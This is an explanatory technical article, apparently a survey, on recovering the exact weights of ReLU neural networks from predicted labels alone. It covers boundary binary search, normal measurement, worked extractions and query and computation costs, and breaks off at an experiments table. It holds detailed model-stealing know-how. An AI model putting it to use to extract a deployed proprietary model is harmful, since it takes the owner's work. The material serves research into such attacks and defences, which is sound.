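# Recovering the exact weights of ReLU networks from predicted labels alone

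## What a label-only attacker sees and what can be recovered

In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs a machine learning model by submitting inputs and reading the answers, without access to its internals. Usually the owner keeps the model on a server and lets customers query it. In the most restricted case, called hard-label or label-only access, each answer is only the predicted class. A customer who sends a photograph might get back the word "dog", without a probability or any other number. Since 2024, cryptographers have published attacks that use only these labels to compute the weights of neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type.

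Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for copying a model. Thieves want a working model without paying to develop it. Attackers on reconnaissance want to study a copy so they can fool the original or learn about its training data. A thief may be content to train a new model on the victim's answers, but such a copy stays approximate. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the attacker knew the details of the victim's training setup, but the copies agreed with the victim on only 93.4% of test images and 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. Reusing the victim's random seeds raised those figures to 93.7% and 65.7%.

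Computing the weights directly avoids that limit. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the task as codebreaking. The weights correspond to a secret key, and the attacker chooses inputs as a cryptanalyst chooses plaintexts to encrypt.

### The network and its label

A fully connected ReLU network takes a list of d₀ numbers x and passes it through a series of layers. Layer i multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix Aᵢ and adds a bias vector bᵢ. Each row of Aᵢ, together with the matching entry of bᵢ, belongs to one neuron. In every layer but the last, the neuron's value v then goes through the function ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. With r hidden layers the whole network is

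f(x) = Aᵣ₊₁ ReLU( … ReLU(A₂ ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) … ) + bᵣ₊₁.

The last layer has one raw output, called a logit, per class, and the label is the class with the largest logit. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered class. A two-class network often has a single output f(x) instead, with label 1 when f(x) > 0 and label 0 otherwise. The literature writes network sizes as strings of numbers, so 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output.

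A neuron is active at x when its value before the ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise. The list of all these states is the activation pattern. Take a 2-2-1 network in which neuron 1 computes x₁, neuron 2 computes x₂, and the output is

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2.

It has four activation patterns, and within each of them the ReLUs disappear from the formula:

| x₁ | x₂ | Active neurons | f(x) | Where f(x) = 0 |
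|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1 and 2 | 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 | between (0, 2) and (1, 0) |
| positive | zero or negative | 1 | 2x₁ − 2 | the ray x₁ = 1 |
| zero or negative | positive | 2 | x₂ − 2 | the ray x₂ = 2 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | none | −2 | nowhere |

In a ReLU network of any size, fixing which neurons are active determines whether each ReLU passes its value through or outputs zero. The layers then combine into a single expression Γx + B, where Γ and B stay constant as long as no neuron switches on or off. A network with n hidden neurons has at most 2ⁿ such activation patterns.

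Two kinds of surface cut through the input space. A neuron's critical hyperplane is where its value before the ReLU is zero. In the example, these hyperplanes are the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Beyond the first layer, the surface is made of flat pieces, because it bends where earlier neurons switch on or off. The decision boundary is where two classes tie, which for a single output means f(x) = 0. In the example, it consists of the three straight pieces in the last column.

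### Five levels of feedback

How much of f the attacker sees depends on the service. Jagielski and colleagues sorted this access into five levels, and later papers use the same levels. Suppose a three-class network computes the logits 2, 1 and −1 for "dog", "cat" and "car". The softmax function turns each logit fᵢ into a probability by dividing exp(fᵢ) by the sum of exp(fⱼ) over all classes. The probabilities here are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

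| Level | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Label | dog |
| Label and score | dog, 0.705 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | dog 0.705, cat 0.259 |
| All scores | dog 0.705, cat 0.259, car 0.035 |
| Logits | dog 2, cat 1, car −1 |

Softmax preserves order, so the label is the same whether the service compares logits or probabilities. The top and bottom rows differ greatly in how much information they provide. A label carries at most one bit for a two-class network and at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for ten classes. In double precision, each class has a 64-bit logit.

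### Why a switching neuron leaves no trace in the label

Attacks on logits depend on critical points, the inputs that lie on some neuron's critical hyperplane. In the two-neuron example, as x₁ grows from −1 to 2 with x₂ held at −1, the output stays at −2 until x₁ = 0, then rises with slope 2 and crosses zero at x₁ = 1. An attacker who reads the output finds the kink at x₁ = 0 and knows that some neuron's value is zero there. The change of slope is the product of the neuron's incoming weight in the direction of travel and its outgoing weight, here 1 × 2. Probing the same point along other input directions gives other products with the same outgoing weight, so dividing one product by another gives the ratio of two of the neuron's incoming weights. The score-based attack of Carlini and colleagues in 2020 starts from the observation that the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero except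 at critical points.

On the same walk, a label-only attacker records label 0 until x₁ = 1 and label 1 from there on. Neuron 1 switches at x₁ = 0, but the label is 0 on both sides of that point. The label changes at x₁ = 1, where neither neuron switches. The attacker learns that f is zero there, but learns nothing about the value of any single neuron.

For that reason, earlier papers listed label-only output as a defence. Jagielski and colleagues wrote that their direct attack "is broken" by this and other limits on the answers. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues named it as a promising approach, along with adding noise and detecting the attack. Both remarks concern the attacks in those papers, and neither group argued that labels contain too little information for a different attack. Nearly all boundary points carry no information about neuron states, and Chen and colleagues, who produced the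 first label-only attack, held that none do. The exceptions are points like (0, 2) and (1, 0) in the example, where the boundary bends because it meets a critical hyperplane. The later attacks use these dual points.

Work on recovering hidden units from labels predates ReLU networks. Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, studied networks of threshold units, which output one of two fixed values depending on the side of a hyperplane on which the input falls. He let the learner ask an oracle for the label of any input, and suggested that a human expert could be the oracle. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, by Baum and Lang, describes the procedure. The learner takes two inputs with different labels, queries their midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. In a threshold network the hidden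 layer's output is constant between hyperplanes, so the point where the label changes must lie on a hidden unit's hyperplane. With n inputs, n points on that hyperplane give n linear equations for the unit's weights. Baum proved that the method learns networks with up to four hidden threshold units in polynomial time, in the "probably approximately correct" sense that the learned network has a high probability of erring on only a small share of inputs. It can fail on larger networks, because several hyperplanes may pass between each available pair of inputs and the search may never find some of them. Even so, on random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, Baum and Lang found at least 197 of the hyperplanes in each of five trials, and the resulting networks classified at least 98% of new inputs correctly. The method doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, because their hidden layer's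 output can vary between hyperplanes and the label can therefore change there too, as it does at x₁ = 1.

### What labels leave undetermined

No attack can determine the victim's original weight values, because many different sets of weights produce identical answers. Two of these ambiguities remain even if the attacker sees logits.

Neurons within a layer have no fixed order. If we swap two rows of Aᵢ, the matching entries of bᵢ, and the matching columns of Aᵢ₊₁, the next layer adds the same terms in a different order.

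A neuron also has no fixed scale. For any c > 0, ReLU(cv) = c·ReLU(v), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the network's output. In the example, neuron 1 could compute 4x₁ and have the outgoing weight ½. A negative factor does not cancel. If v = 3 and c = −1, ReLU(cv) is 0 while c·ReLU(v) is −3. Multiplying by a negative number makes the neuron active on the wrong side of its hyperplane. An attacker therefore has to recover the sign of the factor but not its size.

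Labels also don't determine the scale of the outputs or any function added to all of them. Multiplying the outputs f₁(x), …, f_K(x) by the same constant c > 0 doesn't change which is largest, so nobody can distinguish the scaled network from the original by its labels. With several classes, adding the same function g(x) to every output also preserves the label, because each difference fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) stays the same. A network can implement such a change without new neurons by adding the same row to every row of the last weight matrix and the same number to every entry of the last bias. With d neurons in the last hidden layer, this leaves d + 1 numbers that no query can determine. The attacker can therefore set one class's output to zero and recover the others relative to it. For two classes, this leaves the single output f₁ − f₂, whose sign determines the label.

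Softmax scores reveal more than labels but less than logits. A function g(x) added to every logit cancels from the softmax fraction, so neither scores nor labels reveal it. But the logarithm of the ratio of two scores is exactly fᵢ − fⱼ, so an attacker who sees all the scores knows the overall scale, which a label-only attacker never learns.

Some networks have weights that labels cannot determine even up to these four symmetries. Suppose the example also had a neuron 3 that computes x₁ − 3, with any positive outgoing weight. It is active only where x₁ > 3, and there f(x) is already above 4, so the label is 1 with or without it. Someone reading logits would notice the extra kink at x₁ = 3. But the line x₁ = 3 never meets the decision boundary, and the labels are the same whatever the outgoing weight is, so no number of label queries can determine that weight. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues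 (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, acknowledge that their attack cannot find the weights of a neuron that plays no part in shaping the boundary, and they expect this to be unlikely in normally trained networks. A dead neuron, which is inactive on every input, is less of a problem because it doesn't affect the logits either, so leaving it out of the copy does no harm.

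### When an extraction counts as a success

The standard goal is a functionally equivalent model, one that computes the same function as the victim even if its weights differ. For an attacker with logits, this means equal outputs at every input. Chen and colleagues relaxed the definition to allow for the scale that labels cannot show. In their extended version, an extracted network f̂ is functionally equivalent to the victim f if there is one fixed constant c > 0 such that

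f̂(x) = c·f(x) for every input x.

Computers work with finite precision, so they also give a version with errors, adapted from the 2020 paper of Carlini and colleagues. Two networks are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for some fixed c > 0,

Pr[ |f̂(x) − c·f(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from S.

Here ε is the error that the definition tolerates, and δ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed it. A reported ε depends on the scale of the copy f̂. Dividing f̂ by a thousand also divides c and the error by a thousand, without making the copy any better. The attack of Chen and colleagues sets this scale. For a network with no hidden layer, for instance, it normalises the first weight to 1 or −1, which makes c equal to 1/|w₁|.

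The definition is written for a single output. With several classes, the corresponding requirement would be f̂ᵢ(x) = c·fᵢ(x) + g(x) for every class i, with c and g the same for all classes. Even for one output, the definition requires more than matching labels. Two networks can assign the same class to every input without being multiples of each other, as neuron 3 above shows. An attack that meets the definition therefore has to rely on every neuron in the victim network affecting its decision boundary.

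Checking whether an extraction succeeded is difficult. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. Experimenters instead compare the networks' outputs on a sample of inputs. For δ = 10⁻⁹, Carlini and colleagues compared victim and copy on a billion inputs.

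### The usual assumptions

The label-only papers keep most of the 2020 attack's assumptions but drop the assumption that the attacker sees complete outputs. The attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. All layers are fully connected and all hidden neurons use ReLU. The attacker may submit any vector of real numbers, and the victim computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Chen and colleagues require a single output and call this fundamental to their method. Carlini and colleagues allow any number of classes in their 2024 attack, and ask for "sufficiently high precision" without specifying a number of bits.

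The freedom to submit any real vector helps the attacker considerably. An image service normally accepts only whole pixel values from 0 to 255, so the attacker can halve the range of one pixel only eight times before running out of distinct values. Attacks that locate the boundary by repeated halving need several times as many halvings. The method depends most closely on the ReLU assumption, since everything above requires the network to be linear between switches. Knowledge of the architecture seems more like a convenience, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) attempts extraction without it.

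Some networks cannot be recovered efficiently even when all these conditions hold. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k whose output is nonzero on at most a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. An attacker may need on the order of pᵏ queries to find a nonzero output, even with full access to the logits. For 8-bit pixels and k = 10, that is 2⁸⁰ queries. An efficient attack therefore needs a further assumption about the victim network, usually that ordinary training does not produce networks of this kind.

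## Finding a decision boundary and measuring its direction

A label-only attack starts by using binary search to find points on the decision boundary and measure which way the boundary faces at each of them. For a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, these measurements are enough to recover every weight up to a common scale. Attacks on deeper networks repeat the measurements inside one linear piece after another.

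### Binary search between two labels

Carlini and colleagues begin with two random inputs that the network labels differently. The label must change somewhere on the segment between them, and the attacker closes in on that place by repeated halving, as in Baum and Lang's procedure for threshold networks. If the segment has length D, then k queries leave an interval of length D/2ᵏ, so narrowing it to a length ε takes

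k = log₂(D/ε) queries.

For D = 1 and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ (about 10⁻¹²), the search takes 40 queries. Each further query halves the uncertainty. If the segment crosses the boundary several times, the search ends at one of the crossings.

To find a point near the decision boundary, Chen and colleagues pick a random starting point x and a random direction Δ, then look for two strides, s_slow and s_fast, such that x + s_slow·Δ has the same label as x and x + s_fast·Δ does not. They repeatedly halve the gap between the strides until it is smaller than ε, and keep the point at s_slow. The line may miss the ReLU network's decision boundary, in which case the attacker has to pick another.

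Both versions return a point within ε of the boundary along the search line, where f differs from zero by at most about ε times its slope in that direction. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 2⁻⁵² apart, so rounding limits the halving to roughly 52 useful queries on a segment of length 1. Chen and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁶ for some of their networks, which is already at that limit.

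### Stepping off the boundary and back

Near a boundary point that isn't at a bend, no neuron switches on or off, so the boundary is the flat set of inputs where n·x + B = 0, with normal vector n. The attacker cannot determine the length of n from labels, so they need only the ratios between its coordinates.

To get one ratio, the attacker moves a small distance α from the boundary point along input axis i. This usually leaves the boundary. A second binary search, along another axis j, finds the step β that leads back to it. Both the first and the last point satisfy n·x + B = 0, so the two steps together must leave n·x unchanged:

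α·nᵢ + β·nⱼ = 0, and therefore nᵢ/nⱼ = −β/α.

Carlini and colleagues describe the same procedure but give the ratio as β/α, without the necessary minus sign. For example, suppose the victim computes f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, and the attacker has found the boundary point (0, 1). A step of 0.5 in x₁ raises f to 1. The attacker then searches along x₂ and reaches the boundary again at (0.5, 2), after a step of 1. The formula gives n₁/n₂ = −1/0.5 = −2, so the second weight is −0.5 times the first, which matches f. Without the minus sign, the reconstructed line would still pass through (0, 1) but slope the opposite way.

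### Extracting a linear classifier

Only the sign of the first weight and the bias are still missing. The step of 0.5 in x₁ changed the label to 1, so f grows with x₁ and the first weight is positive. Setting it to 1 gives the weights (1, −0.5). The bias follows because the copy must also be zero at (0, 1), which requires 0 − 0.5 + b = 0, or b = 0.5. The attacker has recovered

f̂(x) = x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

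exactly half of f. As far as labels can tell, this is a complete extraction.

Chen and colleagues use this method for any number of inputs. They first test the sign of each weight by moving the boundary point up and down along the corresponding axis. If the label is 0 in both directions, the weight is zero. They then take one fixed step s₁ along an axis whose weight is not zero, and from there search along each of the other axes for a stride sᵢ with s₁w₁ + sᵢwᵢ = 0. The result is the original classifier divided by |w₁|. They acknowledge that Lowd and Meek had already published different methods for extracting linear functions in 2005.

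With more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own boundary, and the attacker can measure the direction of each boundary's normal but not its length. The lengths are related because, for three classes, the "dog" output minus the "cat" output, plus "cat" minus "car", equals "dog" minus "car". If the attacker can reach all three boundaries and their normals aren't parallel, this equation fixes the relative lengths and leaves only one overall scale unknown.

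Inside a single linear piece, a ReLU network is also a linear classifier. The same routine therefore recovers Γx + B for that piece, up to a positive factor. It doesn't show how the weights of the separate layers combine to form Γ.

### The price of one normal

A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 inputs. The attacker needs one search for the first boundary point and 3,071 more for the ratios. At 40 queries per search, that is 3,072 × 40 = 122,880 queries, plus a few more per search to bracket the crossing before the halving begins.

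An attacker who reads raw outputs can query f once at the starting point and once after a small step along each axis, then divide each change in the output by the step size. This takes 3,073 queries, a fortieth as many as the label-only measurement. It gives the gradient's length as well as its direction, and it works at any input away from a kink, whereas the label-only measurement works only on the boundary.

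No search method could measure a single normal from scratch with many fewer queries. If each of the 3,071 ratios can take any of 2⁴⁰ values, there are 2 to the power of 122,840 possible normals. Each two-class label gives at most one bit, so distinguishing them takes at least 122,840 queries. To use fewer, the attacker must already know something about the normal. In a ReLU network, for example, every normal is a weighted sum of the first layer's weight rows. Once an attacker has recovered a first layer of 256 neurons, each new normal has at most 255 unknown ratios.

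In their experiments, Carlini and colleagues computed the gradient symbolically at boundary points instead of measuring it with label queries. This requires the victim's weights. They described the saving as a constant factor, which is fair for a fixed network, but the number of label queries avoided grows in proportion to the number of network inputs. Because that growth is only linear, the shortcut doesn't affect whether the attack runs in polynomial time.

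The software from that work also uses numerical outputs to find the boundary. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, built on the code and listed where it departs from label-only access. The code uses the gap between logits to detect the boundary and exact gradients to refine the position, although it includes a label-based fallback for the refinement. When they disabled the logit gap in their own version, the number of neuron directions it accepted on a small ReLU network fell from 142 of 256 to 24. They treat this as a fact about the implementation and not as proof that labels are insufficient, but it suggests that the numerical outputs did more than save time. Chen and colleagues ran their searches on labels alone, but on networks with at most four hidden neurons.

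### What can distort the measurement

The formula for the ratio holds if the attacker starts and ends on the same flat piece of the boundary. Take the two-neuron network from the previous section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2, and the boundary point (0.9, 0.2). Near this point, the boundary is the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2, so the correct ratio n₂/n₁ is 0.5. If the attacker moves x₂ by −0.1, the search returns to the boundary after a step of 0.05 in x₁, which gives the correct ratio. A step of −0.4 takes x₂ below zero, where neuron 2 is inactive. The search then meets the boundary at x₁ = 1, after a step of 0.1, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

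The labels don't show that this has happened. A step of +0.4 from the same point stays on the original piece and gives 0.5, so comparing steps in opposite directions would expose the error, but it would take twice as many measurements. Chen and colleagues instead measure each coordinate separately, so a crossing corrupts only that coordinate. They repeat this at many boundary points, group the vectors that agree in all but a few coordinates, and keep the version that occurs much more often.

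Shorter steps make crossings less likely but magnify the error of the binary search. If β is wrong by about ε, the ratio β/α is wrong by about ε/α. With ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the error in the ratio is about 2⁻³⁰ for a step of α = 2⁻¹⁰, but about 2⁻¹⁰ for a step of α = 2⁻³⁰. A smaller ε reduces the error in both cases, until ε reaches the precision limit of 64-bit arithmetic.

Small search errors can grow into much larger errors in the recovered parameters. Chen and colleagues tested this on a 784-2-1 network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s. With a search precision ε of 10⁻¹², the largest parameter error was about 0.0045. With 10⁻¹⁴, it fell to about 0.00003, and the number of queries rose by only 16%. Some of the growth probably comes from later steps of the attack, which solve equations built on these measurements. Chen and colleagues found no clear formula linking search precision to the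 final error, and they recommend a smaller ε when the copy's labels noticeably disagree with the victim's.

If the attacker searches for the boundary along an axis where the normal's coordinate is close to zero, the search may leave the linear piece before reaching it. Suppose the weights are 2 and −0.001. After a step of 0.5 in x₁, the attacker has to move 1,000 units along x₂ to get back to the boundary, and in a ReLU network would almost certainly leave the linear piece on the way. Chen and colleagues' method takes the steps in this order. In the reverse order, a step of 0.5 in x₂ needs a return of only 0.00025 in x₁. The attacker should therefore return along an axis where the normal has a large coordinate, which is easy to recognise because the search along it reaches the boundary soonest.

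With more than two classes, a third class can distort the measurement. Let the outputs for "dog", "cat" and "car" be x₁, x₂ and 1. At (1.1, 1.1) dog and cat tie, and the normal of their boundary is (1, −1). The attacker moves x₁ by −0.3, which gives the label "cat", and then lowers x₂ until the label changes. The tie between dog and cat lies at x₂ = 0.8, but the label changes to "car" at x₂ = 1. The measured ratio of the normal's first component to its second is therefore −1/3 instead of −1. The attacker can detect this mistake by checking that the same two classes meet at both ends of the measurement. Biswas and colleagues warn that a change of competing class can alter the measured orientation even though no neuron has switched, and that numerical error or several neurons switching at once can alter it too. In an attack that looks for bends, any of these can produce a false bend or mix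 the traces of several neurons.

### Why adversarial attacks manage with fewer queries

Adversarial attacks also search decision boundaries, but their aim is to find a small change to an input, often an image, that makes a classifier mislabel it. Some of these attacks use only labels. *SurFree* (2021) traces their main ingredients to 1997 work on digital watermarks, in which the attacker could query a detector that reported only whether an image carried the mark. That work already used binary search to reach the boundary and estimated the gradient there. According to *Sign-OPT*, earlier label-only algorithms typically needed more than 20,000 queries to attack one example. That was a large number for the field, but it is about a sixth of the queries needed to measure one normal exactly at CIFAR-10 size.

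*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduced a widely used attack of this kind. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attacker adds random noise to the original image until the label changes, then finds the boundary by binary search between the noisy image and the original. The attacker estimates the boundary's normal at that point, takes a step along it into the region with the wrong label, and searches for the boundary again. Repeating these steps moves the altered image closer to the original.

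The attack needs fewer queries because it accepts approximate answers. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers whose labels are partly random, lists the original settings. With d inputs, the binary search stops when its interval is d^(−3/2) times the current distance to the original image, which takes about 17 halvings for d = 3,072. To estimate the normal, the attacker queries random points around the boundary point and averages their directions from it, giving each direction a positive or negative sign according to the label.

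We can calculate how good such an average is on a flat boundary. A random direction of length 1 has a component of average size √(2/(πd)) along the normal, and the label gives the sign of that component. After n queries, the average therefore contains about √(2/(πd)) of the true normal and a random sideways part of length about 1/√n. The angle θ between the estimate and the normal satisfies

tan θ ≈ √(πd/(2n)).

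For 3,072 inputs this gives:

| Label queries | Angle between estimate and true normal |
|---|---|
| 100 | 82° |
| 1,000 | 66° |
| 10,000 | 35° |
| 122,880 | 11° |

An adversarial attacker can work with an estimate that is 66° off, because any direction less than 90° from the normal still leads away from a flat boundary on the correct side. Extraction needs a much more accurate estimate. Random sampling is still 11° off after as many queries as binary search uses to measure the whole normal to many digits. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples, so an error of 2⁻²⁰ would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ queries. Binary search needs only one more query per ratio, about 3,000 in all, to halve the error of every ratio. If the sampled points fall on several linear pieces, the average mixes the normals of those pieces, and more sampling doesn't separate them.

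Later methods use fewer queries by measuring less. Because estimating the gradient uses most of the queries, *QEBA* (2020) samples only within a small subspace of possible image changes. This can be enough to find a misleading image, but it doesn't measure the part of the normal outside the subspace.

*RayS* (Jinghui Chen, 2020) searches for the closest decision boundary without estimating its normal. It limits the largest change to any one pixel value and considers only directions in which every value moves up or down by the same amount, which makes the search discrete. The attack flips the direction of whole blocks of values and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. On a linear classifier, the best such direction consists of the signs of the weights, or the opposite signs. Even a perfect search would therefore yield only one bit per weight, and could not distinguish 2x₁ − x₂ +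 1 from x₁ − 5x₂ + 1.

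## Recovering weights by guessing activation patterns

The routine for linear classifiers recovers, up to a positive factor, the affine function Γx + B (a weighted sum plus a constant) that the network computes on one linear piece. On most pieces, Γ mixes the weights of many neurons, and the attacker can't separate them. Chen and colleagues, who presented their attack at the cryptography conference Asiacrypt 2024, look for the few pieces where Γ contains the weights of only one unknown neuron.

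### How a lone active neuron exposes its weights

Consider a first-layer neuron with weight row w and bias b, and a boundary point where it is the only active neuron in its layer. The other first-layer neurons output zero, so the later layers receive nothing but this neuron's value. As long as no later neuron switches, those layers multiply the value by some number G and add a constant B′:

f(x) = G·(w·x + b) + B′.

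Here Γ = G·w is a multiple of the neuron's weight row w. The attacker divides Γ by the absolute value of its first entry, which cancels the magnitude of G. Only the sign of G stays unknown, and a wrong sign would flip the sign of every weight.

The attacker needs to guess this sign only once per hidden layer. At the boundary point, f(x) is zero, and w·x + b is positive because the neuron is active, so G and B′ must have opposite signs. If the later layers are in the same state at all the chosen points, B′ is the same for every neuron in the layer, so G has the same sign for all of them.

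For a neuron in a deeper layer i, the attacker already has the weights of the earlier layers and looks for a boundary point where

- the neuron is the only active one in layer i, and
- every neuron in the earlier layers is active.

The earlier layers then multiply x by a matrix C, the product of the weight matrices that the attacker has recovered. This gives Γ = G·wC, which is one linear equation in the entries of w for each of the d₀ inputs. To solve for w, the network needs at least as many inputs as layer i − 1 has neurons, as image classifiers usually have. An inactive neuron in layer i − 1 would output zero, so its weight would drop out of Γ and the attacker could not solve for it.

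The output works like one more neuron that is always active. The same equations recover its weights from a boundary point where all hidden neurons are active. A network with n hidden neurons therefore needs n + 1 points, one for each hidden neuron and one for the output.

The attacker solves for the biases last. The copy must output zero at all n + 1 points, which gives n + 1 linear equations for the n hidden biases and the output bias. Each recovered neuron has its own unknown scale, but solving for the next layer compensates for it. Chen and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the finished copy equals f divided by a single positive number.

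### An extraction by hand

Two hidden neurons are enough to show the whole calculation. Let the victim be

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ + 2) + 3·ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 1) − 6.

Suppose the attacker has found three boundary points:

| Boundary point | Active neurons | f near the point | What the attacker measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| (−2, −1) | 2 | −3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 | −x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
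| (0.4, 0.2) | 1 and 2 | −x₁ + 7x₂ − 1 | −x₁ + 7x₂ − 1 |

If the attacker guesses that G is positive, the first two measurements give the weight rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1). The output weights u₁ and u₂ must combine these rows into the third measurement:

u₁·(1, 2) + u₂·(−1, 1) = (−1, 7), so u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 3.

Setting the copy to zero at the three points gives equations for the hidden biases b₁ and b₂ and the output bias c:

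2(2 + b₁) + c = 0

3(1 + b₂) + c = 0

2(0.8 + b₁) + 3(−0.2 + b₂) + c = 0

The solution is b₁ = 1, b₂ = 1 and c = −6, so the copy is 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) + 3·ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 1) − 6. Its first neuron's incoming weights are half as large as the victim's and its outgoing weight is twice as large, but the two networks agree on every input.

This calculation used the second column of the table, which a real attacker doesn't have. Labels don't reveal which neurons are active, so the attacker can't tell which of the three points has both neurons active. With three choices for that point and two for the sign of G, there are six candidate networks.

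Four of them violate the method's assumption that the output weights have the same sign. If the attacker takes (−2, −1) as the point with both neurons active, for instance, the output weights come out as −2/3 and 1/3. Choosing (2, 0) also gives mixed signs. The fifth candidate comes from using the points correctly but guessing that G is negative. Its output weights are −2 and −3, which fits the guess, and its biases are −1, −1 and −6. That network never outputs more than −6, so it labels every input 0. Comparing its labels with the victim's on a few inputs rules it out and leaves the correct copy.

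### The full attack

Chen and colleagues run the same procedure in five steps. They first collect boundary points by searching along 8·2ⁿ random lines. They need this many lines to find all n + 1 required activation patterns. If all 2ⁿ patterns were equally common, the chance of missing any particular one would be about e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. In practice, smaller pieces of the boundary are easier to miss.

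The second step is to measure the affine function at each point and merge the duplicates, which leaves N different functions.

Steps three and four are the calculation from the example. The attacker picks n + 1 of the N functions, decides which neuron each belongs to, guesses a sign for every hidden layer, and solves for the weights and then the biases. They repeat this for every possible choice, because the labels don't show which choice is right. Nearly all of the resulting networks are wrong, and in the fifth step the attacker discards them with three filters.

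One filter compares affine functions. The attacker computes the functions a candidate would produce under every activation pattern and checks whether the functions measured on the victim are among them. Because some measurements are faulty, the filter accepts a candidate when the number of matches is at least 95% of the number of functions measured more than once. This test is strongest when the boundary has many more pieces than the attacker used to build the candidate. A single layer of four neurons can produce up to 15 different functions on the boundary. The attacker uses five to build the candidate, which leaves up to ten to test it. With two neurons there are only three functions, and building the candidate uses all of them, so none are left for the test.

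Another filter computes G for each layer from the candidate's own weights and compares its sign with the guess. Wrong choices of points tend to fail this test because the resulting signs are more or less random. The test didn't catch the wrong guess in the example, and it can't catch one in any network with one hidden layer if the points are right, although Chen and colleagues also present it as a check on the guesses. Reversing the guess flips the sign of every first-layer weight and bias, and solving for the output weights then flips their signs too. Each product of an incoming and an outgoing weight stays the same, so the candidate still matches all the measured functions, and G has the sign that the attacker guessed.

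Finally, the attacker runs the surviving candidates on random inputs, a million in the experiments, and keeps the one whose labels most often match the victim's. Some of these comparisons need no new queries because the attacker already collected many labels while searching for the boundary.

### What the attack costs

The attacker collects about 8·2ⁿ boundary points, and measuring the function at each one takes a binary search for every input. With d₀ inputs and search precision ε, the total is about

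8·2ⁿ · d₀ · log₂(1/ε) queries.

For a 2048-4-1 network with ε = 10⁻¹², the formula gives 128 × 2,048 × 39.9, or about 10.4 million queries. This matches the 2^23.32 that Chen and colleagues report. The formula is less accurate for a 25120-4-1 network with ε = 10⁻¹⁴, where it predicts about 150 million queries but the experiment used 90 million.

By the formula of Chen and colleagues, each additional neuron doubles the number of queries, so the number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Carlini and colleagues describe this attack as needing "a polynomial number of queries", though a footnote restricts the claim to some of the parameters and some architectures. The number is polynomial only if the number of neurons stays fixed, in which case it grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

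Computation grows much faster. The attacker chooses n + 1 functions from a list of up to about 2ⁿ, which allows roughly (2ⁿ)ⁿ⁺¹ = 2^(n²+n) choices. With k hidden layers there are 2ᵏ combinations of sign guesses, and each candidate requires solving up to about n systems of linear equations. Chen and colleagues therefore put the computation at about

n · 2^(n²+n+k) operations.

For 784 inputs, one hidden layer and ε = 10⁻¹⁴, the two formulas give:

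| Hidden neurons | Queries | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2²⁰ | 2⁸ |
| 4 | 2²² | 2²³ |
| 8 | 2²⁶ | 2⁷⁶ |
| 16 | 2³⁴ | 2²⁷⁷ |
| 128 | 2¹⁴⁶ | 2¹⁶⁵²⁰ |

The operation count overstates the work for small networks, because it counts the same set of points once for every order of the neurons. With four neurons in one layer, the attacker can fill the five roles from 15 functions in 15,015 ways. The two sign guesses double this to 30,030 candidates, which an ordinary computer can test. With eight neurons, there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ candidates. Testing them at a million per second would take about 6,000 years, although a patient attacker could still send the 2²⁶ (about 70 million) queries.

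Chen and colleagues name the search through combinations of boundary points as the bottleneck of their attack, but later papers attribute the exponential running time to the search for neuron signs. Carlini and colleagues write that the main bottleneck was an exhaustive search over the signs of all neurons in a layer, and they estimate that the attack would take 2²⁵⁶ time on their CIFAR-10 network, whose widest layers have 256 neurons. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, also attribute the exponential cost to the signs. However, Chen and colleagues guess only one sign per hidden layer, which makes 16 combinations for the four hidden layers of the CIFAR-10 network. For its 832 hidden neurons, Chen and colleagues' formula gives about 2⁶⁹³⁰⁷⁰ operations, so the estimate of 2²⁵⁶ is far too low.

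### Experiments on small networks

Chen and colleagues first attacked networks with random weights. The table lists their results at the finer of the two search precisions they tried on each network:

| Network | Parameters | Search precision | Queries (millions) | Largest parameter error |
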